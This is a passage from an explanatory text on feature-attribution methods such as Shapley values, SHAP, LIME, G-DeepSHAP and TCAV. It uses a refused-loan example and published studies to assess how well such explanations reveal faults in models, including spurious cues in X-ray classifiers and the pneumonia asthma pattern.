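Here *F* is the set of all inputs and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The term *v(S)* is the model's prediction when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The square bracket is the change in the prediction when input *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, both fractions are one half, which gives the averages above.

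The shares always add up to the difference between the two predictions, here 12 + 5 = 17, so no part of the difference is left out or counted twice. Papers call this property "additivity", "efficiency" or "local accuracy". It also puts the shares in the units of the prediction, so the engineer can say "12 points of risk" rather than just "important". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) combines additivity with two further requirements: an absent input must get no credit, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. The paper shows that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one share per input, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. The proof takes the definition of "absent" as given, and the choice of definition can change the shares a great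 deal.

Even though the shares are additive, undoing a change may not remove exactly its share. If the engineer restores the true income, the risk falls by 14 points, to 7%, although income's share is 12 points. The model adds 4 points when a low income and a low score occur together. The Shapley value gives each input half of these points, but restoring the income removes all 4.

At 7%, the applicant is under the bank's limit and gets the loan. A new attribution would assign 0 points to income and 3 to the credit score. The misread payslip had therefore also inflated the credit score's contribution, even though the score itself was correct. The original attribution of 12 and 5 points described the model correctly but did not reveal the misreading.

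### How SHAP and LIME estimate the shares

Computing exact Shapley values for two inputs takes four runs of the model, and each further input doubles the number, so 22 inputs need about 4 million. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), notes that the computation is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows. In practice, people use estimates, or shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

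SHAP is the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced. Its general-purpose member, Kernel SHAP, works with any model that the engineer can run:

1. Pick many different groups of inputs.
2. For each group, keep the applicant's values for the inputs in it, fill in the rest from the baseline, and record the model's prediction.
3. Fit a linear equation to the predictions, with one coefficient for each input. The coefficients are the shares.

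The third step produces Shapley values because of how it weights the groups. With *M* inputs, a group that keeps *k* of them has the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

The groups with no inputs and with all inputs have infinite weight, so the equation must match the reference applicant and the refused applicant exactly. At the bank, it must start at 4% and reach 21%. The coefficients that come closest to the two middle rows of the table are 12 and 5. With these, the equation gives 16% (4 + 12) where the model gives 14%, and 9% (4 + 5) where the model gives 7%. These errors remain because the inputs interact in the model, and a sum of two separate effects cannot reproduce an interaction.

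Some models don't require sampling. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. For models built from decision trees, which are common in lending, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) is slightly older and also fits a linear equation, but the equation describes how the model behaves close to the case in question. To explain the classification of a text, LIME deletes words at random, thousands of times, and records the model's output for each version. It then fits an equation that uses only a few of the words, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. For images, it greys out patches instead.

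Suppose LIME is run on all four files in the bank's table and halves a file's weight for each input that has the reference value. The best-fitting equation then gives about 12.7 points to the income and 5.7 to the score. These add up to 18.3, not 17, because LIME does not force the equation through the two end points. But LIME's values are closer than the Shapley values to 14 and 7, the drops from restoring one input in the applicant's actual file. Lundberg and Lee treat the lack of additivity as a defect, and it is one for somebody who needs a complete account of the 17 points. An engineer who only wants to know where to start would check the income first with either method.

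Ribeiro and colleagues also show how such shares can expose a fault in a model. They trained a classifier to tell online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that for one message it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model had learned to rely on the headers, a fault of the same kind as in the tennis racket example, and testing did not reveal it because the test messages had the same headers.

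Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If a model labels photographs as "retro" because they are sepia-toned, greying out patches cannot reveal this, because the tone covers the whole picture. And if the model behaves too irregularly even near the case being explained, no short linear equation will describe it. An engineer can measure how well the equation fits the sampled outputs before relying on it. Methods that use sampling can also assign different shares to the inputs from one run to the next, so it is worth repeating an attribution before acting on a small difference.

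### How the baseline changes the answer

The choice of reference applicant determines what the shares explain. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) demonstrate this in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* with a neural network that predicts whether a person will die within 15 years. The network was trained on an American health survey that began in the 1970s. They explain its prediction for a 74-year-old man twice.

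Comparing the man with people drawn at random from the survey gives his age and gender much of the credit for his predicted risk, which is reasonable because many of those people are younger or female. Comparing him only with older men gives gender no credit, because everyone in the comparison shares it, and gives age less. Physical activity becomes much more important. The man, the model and the prediction are the same both times, but the question changes from why his risk differs from the general population's to why it differs from other older men's. An epidemiologist would normally ask the second question, and a doctor might too, because the man can't change his age.

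The reason for the rise in physical activity's share is less clear. In their 2021 preprint, which has the same title, Chen, Lundberg and Lee explain it by the comparison group, since older people are less active than the general population. The published version instead suggests that activity may do more to extend an active life at older ages. The shares alone aren't enough to determine whether the rise comes from the baseline or from an effect of activity on human health.

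They recommend grouping people automatically by characteristics people cannot change, such as age and sex, and using the group closest to the person as the baseline. In their test, this gave a better ranking of the inputs that mattered for older men than a baseline from the whole population. However, the test replaced each input with the average for older men, which favours attributions made with that baseline.

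A baseline of many cases is usually safer than a single one, because an input that matches the single case gets no credit. Image researchers often use an all-black picture as the single baseline. When Chen, Lundberg and Lee did this to explain pictures of black objects, the objects' pixels received almost none of the credit. Averaging over 1,000 training images as baselines corrected this. The correct procedure is to calculate the shares against each baseline case separately and then average them. Calculating them once against an average case gives a different result unless the model is linear.

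At the bank, the choice of baseline could hide the fault. Suppose the engineer uses two reference applicants with the same high credit score, and the software has misread the second one's income as 420 too. Compared with the first, income still accounts for 12 points and the credit score for 5. The second has a predicted risk of 14%, and compared with that applicant, income accounts for none of the 7-point difference and the credit score for all of it. Both inputs then average 6 points. If the payslip software misreads many applications and the engineer draws the baseline from recent ones, income looks less important as the fault becomes more common. Drawing the baseline from files that someone has checked by hand avoids this.

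A related choice is how to fill in the inputs outside the group. One option is to take values from other people regardless of the inputs already fixed. This breaks the connections between inputs and can create implausible applicants, such as one with an income of 420 and a repayment of 2,000. The other option is to average only over people who resemble the applicant on the fixed inputs. This preserves the connections but can give credit to an input that the model never uses. If the bank's file included a job title that the model ignored, the title could still receive some credit because it is correlated with income. Chen, Lundberg and Lee prefer the first option for debugging, because an engineer needs to know which inputs the model's calculation depends on. They add that the original SHAP paper defined absence in the second way but in effect calculated the first, because the second way's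 averages are hard to estimate.

### Passing the shares back through several models

The credit score received 5 of the 17 points, but it is itself the output of another company's model. An applicant can't do much with "your credit score", and an engineer can't tell from it whether something went wrong earlier. The method that Chen, Lundberg and Lee propose, called G-DeepSHAP, passes those 5 points back to the inputs of the score. Each of these inputs receives a part of the 5 points in proportion to its part in the change of the score:

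share of the risk = the score's share × (points of score due to the input ÷ total change in the score)

Suppose the applicant's score is 60 points below the reference, 45 because of late payments and 15 because of a short credit history. Late payments then receive 5 × 45/60 = 3.75 points of risk and the short history 5 × 15/60 = 1.25. With the 12 points for income, the total is still 17. In a longer chain, the method repeats this step for each earlier model. With several reference applicants, it does the whole calculation for each one and averages the results.

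Kernel SHAP could also divide the 17 points among all the original inputs, but only for somebody who can run every model in the chain, and the bank and the scoring company are unlikely to show each other their models. G-DeepSHAP doesn't require them to. They agree on the reference applicants, then the bank calculates the shares for its own model's inputs and sends the company the 5 points that belong to the score. The company divides these using its own model and sends back 3.75 and 1.25. The bank can then give the applicant reasons in terms of late payments and credit history, but it has to trust the company's division, and the company has to be willing to take part.

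The proportional step is an approximation, though it is exact if every model in the chain is linear. Suppose late payments lowered a different applicant's score by 45 points and a long credit history raised it by 45. The score would equal the reference, so the method would give both inputs a share of zero, even though either alone would have changed the predicted risk. A share of zero therefore doesn't prove that an earlier input had no effect.

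Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested the method on a simulated chain of models much like the bank's, using real applications for credit secured on a home. They divided 22 inputs among a "fraud" model, a credit model and a bank model that also received the other two models' scores. All three models, including the "fraud" model, were trained to predict repayment. When the bank model was explained alone, the two scores were among its most important inputs. Passing the scores' shares back to the inputs behind them showed that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since the last missed payment.

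This last result is odd because, according to the paper, the credit model treated a low number of months since a missed payment as a sign of a good borrower, when a recent missed payment ought to be a bad sign. The paper doesn't discuss this. One possible cause is a placeholder number for people who have never missed a payment, which a model would treat as a very short time. An engineer who saw only "credit score" in the explanation would have had no reason to investigate.

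To check the shares, the researchers used an *ablation test*. They set the inputs with the largest positive shares to baseline values and measured how far the prediction fell, then did the same with the largest negative shares and measured how far it rose. After they replaced five inputs, G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods that sample the whole chain. It was several orders of magnitude faster than Kernel SHAP and IME (another sampling method for Shapley values) and about ten times faster than LIME, which also did much worse on the test. In a second experiment, a neural network extracted features from pictures of handwritten digits, and a tree-based model used them to pick out the zeros. G-DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than the alternatives. On the ablation test, it beat Kernel SHAP and LIME and roughly matched IME.

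These results are good evidence that the shares reflect the models, but neither experiment included a fault to find. A third experiment did, but it attributed a model's errors instead of its predictions, a technique better suited to monitoring. The researchers recommend the method for debugging and for suggesting scientific ideas. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer a simple model or a full calculation of exact values, though they acknowledge that neither is feasible when the models belong to different companies, as in lending, their main example.

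### Rules, people and wrong data

The applicant is complaining about a refusal, but the shares so far explain only the predicted risk of 21%, which the 10% rule turns into a refusal. According to the table, the misread income leads to a refusal whatever the credit score, and the lower score never does by itself. The Shapley values for the *decision* therefore attribute the refusal entirely to the income. If the engineer instead passed the refusal back through the rule in proportion, as G-DeepSHAP does between models, the score would receive 5/17 of the attribution, or 29%, for a refusal that it did not affect. Proportional division works poorly at a sharp threshold, and a bank that lists the credit score as a reason for this refusal would be wrong even though the score did raise the predicted risk.

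The reviewer is harder to include, because nobody can have a person review every mixture of two files. The payslip software could in principle be added to the chain, but the result would depend on which inputs the engineer listed for it. The printed income is 4,200 on both payslips, so it would receive a share of zero. If the software loses zeros only on one payroll company's layout, and the engineer listed the layout as an input, the layout would receive the 12 points. But an engineer who thought to list the layout would already suspect the software, and it would be quicker to compare its output with the payslip, as in component replacement.

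### Attribution at production scale

A live system can constrain the choice of method as much as the engineer's question does, and its speed requirements can rule out a method that might have suited the question better. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares eight versions of Shapley attribution for use in high-stakes settings. It leaves out versions that model the causal connections between inputs or generate realistic combinations of them, partly because production risk systems must return answers within milliseconds.

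Much of the latest work tries to remove this constraint. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) lets the user set the largest acceptable error and does only as much calculation as that requires. For a statistical survival model with 396,065 inputs, this cut the average time for an explanation from 311 seconds to 0.36, not counting some preparation. The guarantee covers only the calculation, not errors from computer rounding or from estimating the baseline. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds the attribution into the model, a network trained in advance to make predictions from many different tables of data. An explanation takes 0.06 seconds, against 610 for Kernel SHAP, and the two sets of shares agree closely (R² of 0.963, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model predicts about as well as one without the addition. Kernel SHAP is itself an estimate, so the comparison shows that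 the fast method can replace the slow one, but any mistake in the choice of baseline would carry over.

Banks can also cooperate by training one model together instead of linking separate ones. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) describes a model trained this way and uses GradientShap to attribute its predictions. GradientShap moves from the baseline to the actual input in small steps, measures how sensitive the output is to each input at each step, and averages the results. This requires access to the model's internal calculations. The banks have that access for a shared model, but the invented bank does not have it for the credit score it gets from outside.

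### Attribution from records alone

Sometimes an investigator can't run the model, or must pay to run it. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, point out that explaining one answer from a commercial language model takes 500 further requests with SHAP's default settings and 5,000 with LIME's. Their method needs only a record of past inputs and outputs. It learns from this record how much each value of each input should change the guess about the output, then adds up the changes. It hides inputs at random during training so that the sum gives a reasonable guess from whatever inputs remain.

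Rawal and colleagues tested the method on a language model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts. On ordinary hardware, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds, because the method had to learn from the whole record, and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. The passages the method identified as important also matched those marked by human annotators slightly better than SHAP's did (0.77 against 0.74; random marking scored 0.47). Rawal and colleagues note that this measures agreement with people's judgement of the case and doesn't establish that the explanation is better.

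Without access to a model, the usual approach is to train a *mimic*, a second model that imitates the first, and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues show the problem with this by repeating a 2021 investigation by the news organisation The Markup into how Amazon ranks products. They trained several mimics, which predicted the rankings with 69% to 72% accuracy. SHAP and LIME gave the inputs noticeably different shares of the prediction depending on the mimic, so a company could dispute any finding by choosing another mimic. Rule of Thumb, applied directly to the recorded rankings, gave the most importance to whether the product was an Amazon brand. It also identified whether Amazon was the seller as important, which the explanations of the mimics had missed.

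But Rule of Thumb measures how well an input predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. Rawal and colleagues trained a model on medical data they had altered so that age had no correlation with diabetes. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance, while Rule of Thumb gave it almost none. Rawal and colleagues count this in favour of Rule of Thumb because their aim there was to learn about diabetes. An engineer repairing the model would want the SHAP and LIME result, because the model's predictions did change with age when they should not have.

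The emphasis on prediction could, however, help find faults outside the model. Rule of Thumb can include facts that the model never received. Rawal and colleagues use this to check whether race, gender or politics predicted a language model's choices among job applicants, and found that they hardly did. The bank's engineer could likewise add the payslip layout to the record of past applications. If one layout predicted unusually high risk scores, the engineer would have reason to compare those payslips with the incomes that reached the model.

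## Testing whether an explanation method finds real faults

An explanation method can run in milliseconds and satisfy every mathematical requirement yet still miss the fault an engineer is looking for. To learn whether it finds a given kind of fault, engineers must test it on models that have the fault and on models that don't. Two numbers measure its performance, as they do for a medical test. The *detection rate* is the share of models with the fault that the method flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of models without it that the method flags.

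Suppose a company has 1,000 models, 5% of which rely on a spurious cue. A method flags 60% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 285 | 315 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 665 | 685 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 315 flagged models, about 9.5%, are faulty. A flag roughly doubles the chance of a fault, from 5%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 3%. If *p* is the share of models that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

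$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of flagged models that are faulty only to 15% (50 of 335). Cutting the false-alarm rate from 30% to 5% would increase it to 39%, because sound models outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1 and cause most of the alarms. The result also depends on how likely a fault was before the test. If an engineer has reason to put that chance at 50%, a flag raises it to 67%, even at the original detection and false-alarm rates. A method can therefore be useful for following up a suspicion but nearly useless for screening models that nobody suspects.

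Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found that one in three papers on explanation methods offered only anecdotal evidence. An anecdote usually shows a method catching a fault in a faulty model, as when LIME exposed the classifier that relied on message headers. This gives some evidence that the method can detect faults, but no evidence about how often it raises false alarms.

### Planted cues in X-rays and photographs of dogs

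Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the model relies on a tag the hospital adds to the images.

The researchers planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each cue was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and they added it to the training images of one class only. For instance, in the hand X-rays, which a model uses to estimate the stage of a child's bone development, the letters "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the researchers class the blur as non-visible.

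They used a *spurious score* to confirm that each model had learned its cue. To compute it, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model did not assign to the cue's class, then measured the share that switched to that class. They counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. Without this step, nobody could tell whether a heat map that didn't highlight the tag had missed the model's reliance on it or correctly shown that the model didn't use it.

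The researchers then compared heat maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. By their guide, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. They made three comparisons:

- *Known-cue detection* uses images that contain the cue and compares a faulty model's heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* uses images without the cue and compares the heat maps of faulty and sound models. A high value is bad, because nothing in the maps would alert the engineer.
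- *False alarm* uses images that contain the cue and again compares faulty and sound models. A high value is bad, because a sound model then looks like a faulty one.

For the hand X-rays, the four heat-map methods gave these ranges:

| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

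The maps of faulty models highlighted the tag but failed to pick out the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. The maps of sound models also tended to highlight the tag, although those models ignored it. This was worst for the dog photographs, where sound models' maps matched the ideal map for a faulty model at 0.73 to 0.81 and faulty models' maps matched it at 0.71 to 0.88, so an engineer could hardly have told the two apart.

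Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no sign of the tag or the stripes on images without the cue, but their figures are less clear. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity by their own guide, so the maps did differ. But maps from two sound models might differ as much, and an engineer with a single model has nothing to compare it with.

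The researchers also tested TCAV, a concept-based method. The engineer supplies example images of a concept, such as X-rays with tags, and TCAV measures how sensitive the model's score for a class is to that concept. It exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, missed the blur, and was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. When they tested only the bones and joints a radiologist would inspect, faulty and sound models looked alike. An automatic search for concepts didn't solve this, because the software that divides images into candidate concepts isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did badly with the other cues. Ranking training images by their influence on a prediction had a similar weakness, because images with the cue rose in the ranking only when the engineer had chosen to explain an image that contained it.

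Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and did not tell the other. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
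|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. The paper concludes that no method was effective without a warning, which is slightly harsher than its table supports. People who saw heat maps or TCAV scores without a warning rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, so the explanations did make them warier. But a rating of 3 means they were undecided, and medians don't show how many people would have stopped the faulty model or rejected the sound one.

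These results all concern images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on text, in which Bastings and colleagues (2021) found that a method's success depended on the task and the cue.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between kinds of explanation. They demonstrate this with artificial heat maps for a simple task with a planted stripe. "Ideal" maps that highlighted exactly the right region scored 1.000 for known-cue detection, and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. The cause-for-concern values were also almost identical, at 0.991 and 0.996.

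Their alternative measures how accurately a classifier can tell from an explanation whether the explained model is faulty. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. They then trained the classifier on explanations of 70 of each and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30 of each. It was 82% accurate with the ideal maps and 51% accurate with the noise, compared with 50% for guessing.

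The researchers applied the test to real explanation methods and two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, using a small square, a stripe or random noise as the cue. On flat shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time when given heat maps and 80% to 89% when given influential training images. On three-dimensional shapes, it was right between 99% and 100% of the time when given heat maps. It did almost as well when the image lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, even though the researchers could see nothing wrong in the heat map.

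So the explanations contained information about the fault that people failed to see. This fairly corrects the idea that the maps contain no such information, but the paper's claim about *unknown* cues is too strong. The classifier was trained on 140 models labelled by whether they relied on that same cue. An engineer who could produce such a collection would already know what to look for. A stricter test would train the classifier on several kinds of cue and try it on a kind that was not in its training data.

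Accuracy on an equal mix of faulty and sound models can also overstate how useful a method is when faults are rare. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones, which gives it 80% accuracy on the equal mix. If only 5% of models are faulty, about 17% of those it flags would be faulty.

### Randomised models and conflicting methods

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and others, 2018) describes two checks that need no planted fault. One replaces the numbers a network has learned with random ones, so that it can no longer recognise anything. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it has nothing real to learn. In both cases, a heat map that reflects what the network has learned should change. If it doesn't, it is probably tracing the outlines of objects in the picture.

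Adebayo and colleagues (2022) note that one family of methods, which includes Guided Backpropagation, produces maps that hardly depend on the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation was still the best of the four heat-map methods at highlighting a known tag, scoring 0.81, but it also had the highest false-alarm value. A method that picks out anything with sharp edges will highlight a tag whether or not the model uses it, so a trial on faulty models alone would have led to choosing the wrong method. Passing a randomisation check is also weak evidence. The simplest heat-map method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, does depend on the learned parameters, yet it still gave false alarms.

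Methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues named the *disagreement problem* in 2022. Some disagreements arise because the methods answer different questions. For the refused loan applicant, Shapley values gave income 12 points and the credit score 5, but changing the baseline made the two equal. Both results were correct. Such differences become a problem when an engineer has not decided which question to ask and keeps the answer that looks right. Tests of faithfulness can disagree too. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe tests that randomise the model, alter the input or retrain the model without certain inputs, and a method can pass some of these and fail others.

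The 34 researchers and practitioners in their survey had little help in choosing an explanation method. Eighteen chose one because it was easy to use or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it (they could give several reasons). To check the explanations, 15 compared them with expert knowledge, 12 used quantitative measures, and 4 ran a user study. Agreement with experts is an awkward test of whether a method finds faults, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong to an expert.

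### An impossibility theorem

Mathematical guarantees don't settle which method to use either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. *Complete* means additive. *Linear* means that if one model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline. The result holds for "moderately rich" classes of model, which include neural networks, and for common tasks such as identifying spurious cues.

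An explanation method can be complete and still not help. Suppose two versions of the bank's model depend only on income, and both put the risk at 4% for an income of 4,200 and 14% for an income of 420. Any complete method must attribute the 10-point difference to income in both versions. In one version, the risk falls steadily as income rises from 420. In the other, it first rises to 17% at an income of 600 and then falls. An engineer who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would lower the risk can't learn this from the 10 points, but can find out by running each model once with an income of 600.

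The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they fail on the models people actually use. It does not cover models too simple to count as moderately rich, or methods that lack one of the two properties, though lacking one is not in itself a reason to use a method. It also does not rule out answering the engineer's question by other means. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once someone has defined the task, simply running the model many times can do better than complex attribution methods.

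*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also gives a positive result for methods that credit groups of inputs instead of individual ones.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Explanations have helped to find serious faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams reported models that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found that most of their performance came from features unrelated to the disease.

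The researchers had reason to distrust their models before they applied any explanation method. The usual training data combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital with 408 positive ones from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly. When the researchers tested their models on X-rays from Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Neither simpler models nor a stricter definition of a positive case improved the result.

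The researchers then used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. The researchers also trained networks to turn a negative X-ray into a convincing positive one and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also often added or removed the letters.

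The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received the lettering style more common in positive images. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models relied on how the patient was positioned.

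The explanations worked here because the researchers already suspected a shortcut, knew how the data sources differed and could test each candidate by editing images. In the arithmetic above, a fault was likely from the start, and a more reliable test checked what the explanations flagged. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their experiment doesn't quite support this. It included no sound models, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate, and the test on Spanish X-rays had already revealed a problem.

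Testing at another hospital isn't enough. The models could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If either is related to the diagnosis in the same way at both places, a model that relies on it will pass the external test.

### A model that people can read

Somebody already had a suspicion in the COVID-19 case, but in the 1990s researchers working on pneumonia found a fault that nobody was looking for. They had trained models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of these models, a list of rules, included the rule that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia.

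*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), reports that the team showed the rule to the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in these patients that hospitals admitted them at once, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough to bring their death rate below average. If a hospital had used the prediction to send asthmatics home, they would have lost the treatment that made them appear low-risk.

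The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset, it had a 0.86 chance of ranking a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the inputs. The team assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew several ways to correct it. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive care and looked low-risk for the same reason.

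Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a model that adds up a separate graph for each input and for a few pairs of inputs. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason. The heart rate graph showed no recorded rates between 40 and 120, because the records gave normal rates as 0. A similar graph at the bank, shown with the number of applicants at each income, might reveal a suspicious cluster around 420.

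Readers could find these patterns without suspecting them in advance because the 56 graphs showed the whole model. A heat map shows only what mattered in one image. The readers also needed to know enough medicine to doubt what they saw, and needed doctors to explain it. Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the uncorrected model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual treatment.

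Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explanations of unreadable ones. A readable model needs no separate explanation that could be wrong, and it is often nearly as accurate. On the pneumonia data, the sum of graphs scored 0.858, while two less readable methods scored 0.846 and 0.849.

There are also reasons for doubt. The 1990s project lost a good deal of accuracy on its other dataset by rejecting the network. People also overlook faults in models they can read. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) in which participants struggled to spot a simple house-price model's mistakes even when they could see its weights. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a readable design for large language models.

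### Removing a cue and retraining

For images, a *concept bottleneck model* partly answers the last of these objections. One part of the model scores the image for concepts people can recognise, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and a simple second part predicts the label from those scores. An expert can read the list of concepts and delete any that should not affect the label.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested whether deleting concepts repairs the model. One of its datasets contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matches the bird. Six users marked the concepts they considered spurious. The researchers then measured accuracy on the group of images where each model did worst, because relying on the background does the most harm there.

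| Treatment | Model with named concepts | Model with image patches as concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Unwanted concepts deleted | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Deleted, then retrained on the same data | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Deleted, then retrained with CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Deletion alone nearly halved the accuracy of the model with named concepts, probably because it had few other concepts to use. After ordinary retraining, the model relied on the background again through different concepts. When users had deleted concepts such as "beach" and "lake", it used "water" instead, and for landbirds it replaced "forest" with "bamboo".

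CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's method, also changes the training data. It uses the deleted concepts to estimate which background each photograph has. It then gives more weight to photographs whose bird and background don't match, and mixes unwanted backgrounds into some of the photographs whose bird and background do match. The gains are large but vary widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the 51.9%. The users also knew that they were looking for spurious concepts, so the experiment is mainly evidence about repairing faults.

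The same caution applies to the pneumonia model. Setting the effect of asthma to zero is easy, but part of that effect may remain in the model through other inputs, such as chronic lung disease.

### From an explanation to a test

The evidence supports a working rule of treating an explanation as a hypothesis about the model, then testing it by changing the suspected input, or retraining the model without that input, and measuring the effect.

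A useful hypothesis makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. The hypothesis that the model relies on the tag, for example, predicts that adding a tag to a clean X-ray will change the answer. The spurious score measures this change. The engineer should test many images and also make a control edit of the same size elsewhere in each, because any clumsy edit may change the model's answer. Rerunning the bank's model with an income of 4,200 instead of 420 was a similar test. It confirmed that the refusal depended on income, but only the payslip could show that 420 was wrong.

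When a suspected input is hard to edit, such as a patient's sex in an X-ray, the engineer can retrain the model on data in which that input no longer predicts the label, then compare the original and retrained models on cases where the input suggests the wrong label. Average accuracy is a poor guide because it can stay high while the model fails on those cases. Someone who knows the subject and how people will use the prediction must still judge whether relying on the input is a fault, because neither editing nor retraining can determine that.

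A follow-up test can make even a poor explanation method useful. Suppose the company at the start of this section runs an editing test on its 315 flagged models, and the test catches 90% of the faulty ones with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would correctly flag about 27 of the 30 faulty models and wrongly flag about 14 of the 285 sound ones. About two in three of the models flagged by both methods would then be faulty, up from fewer than one in ten with the explanation method alone, provided that the two methods don't tend to err on the same models.

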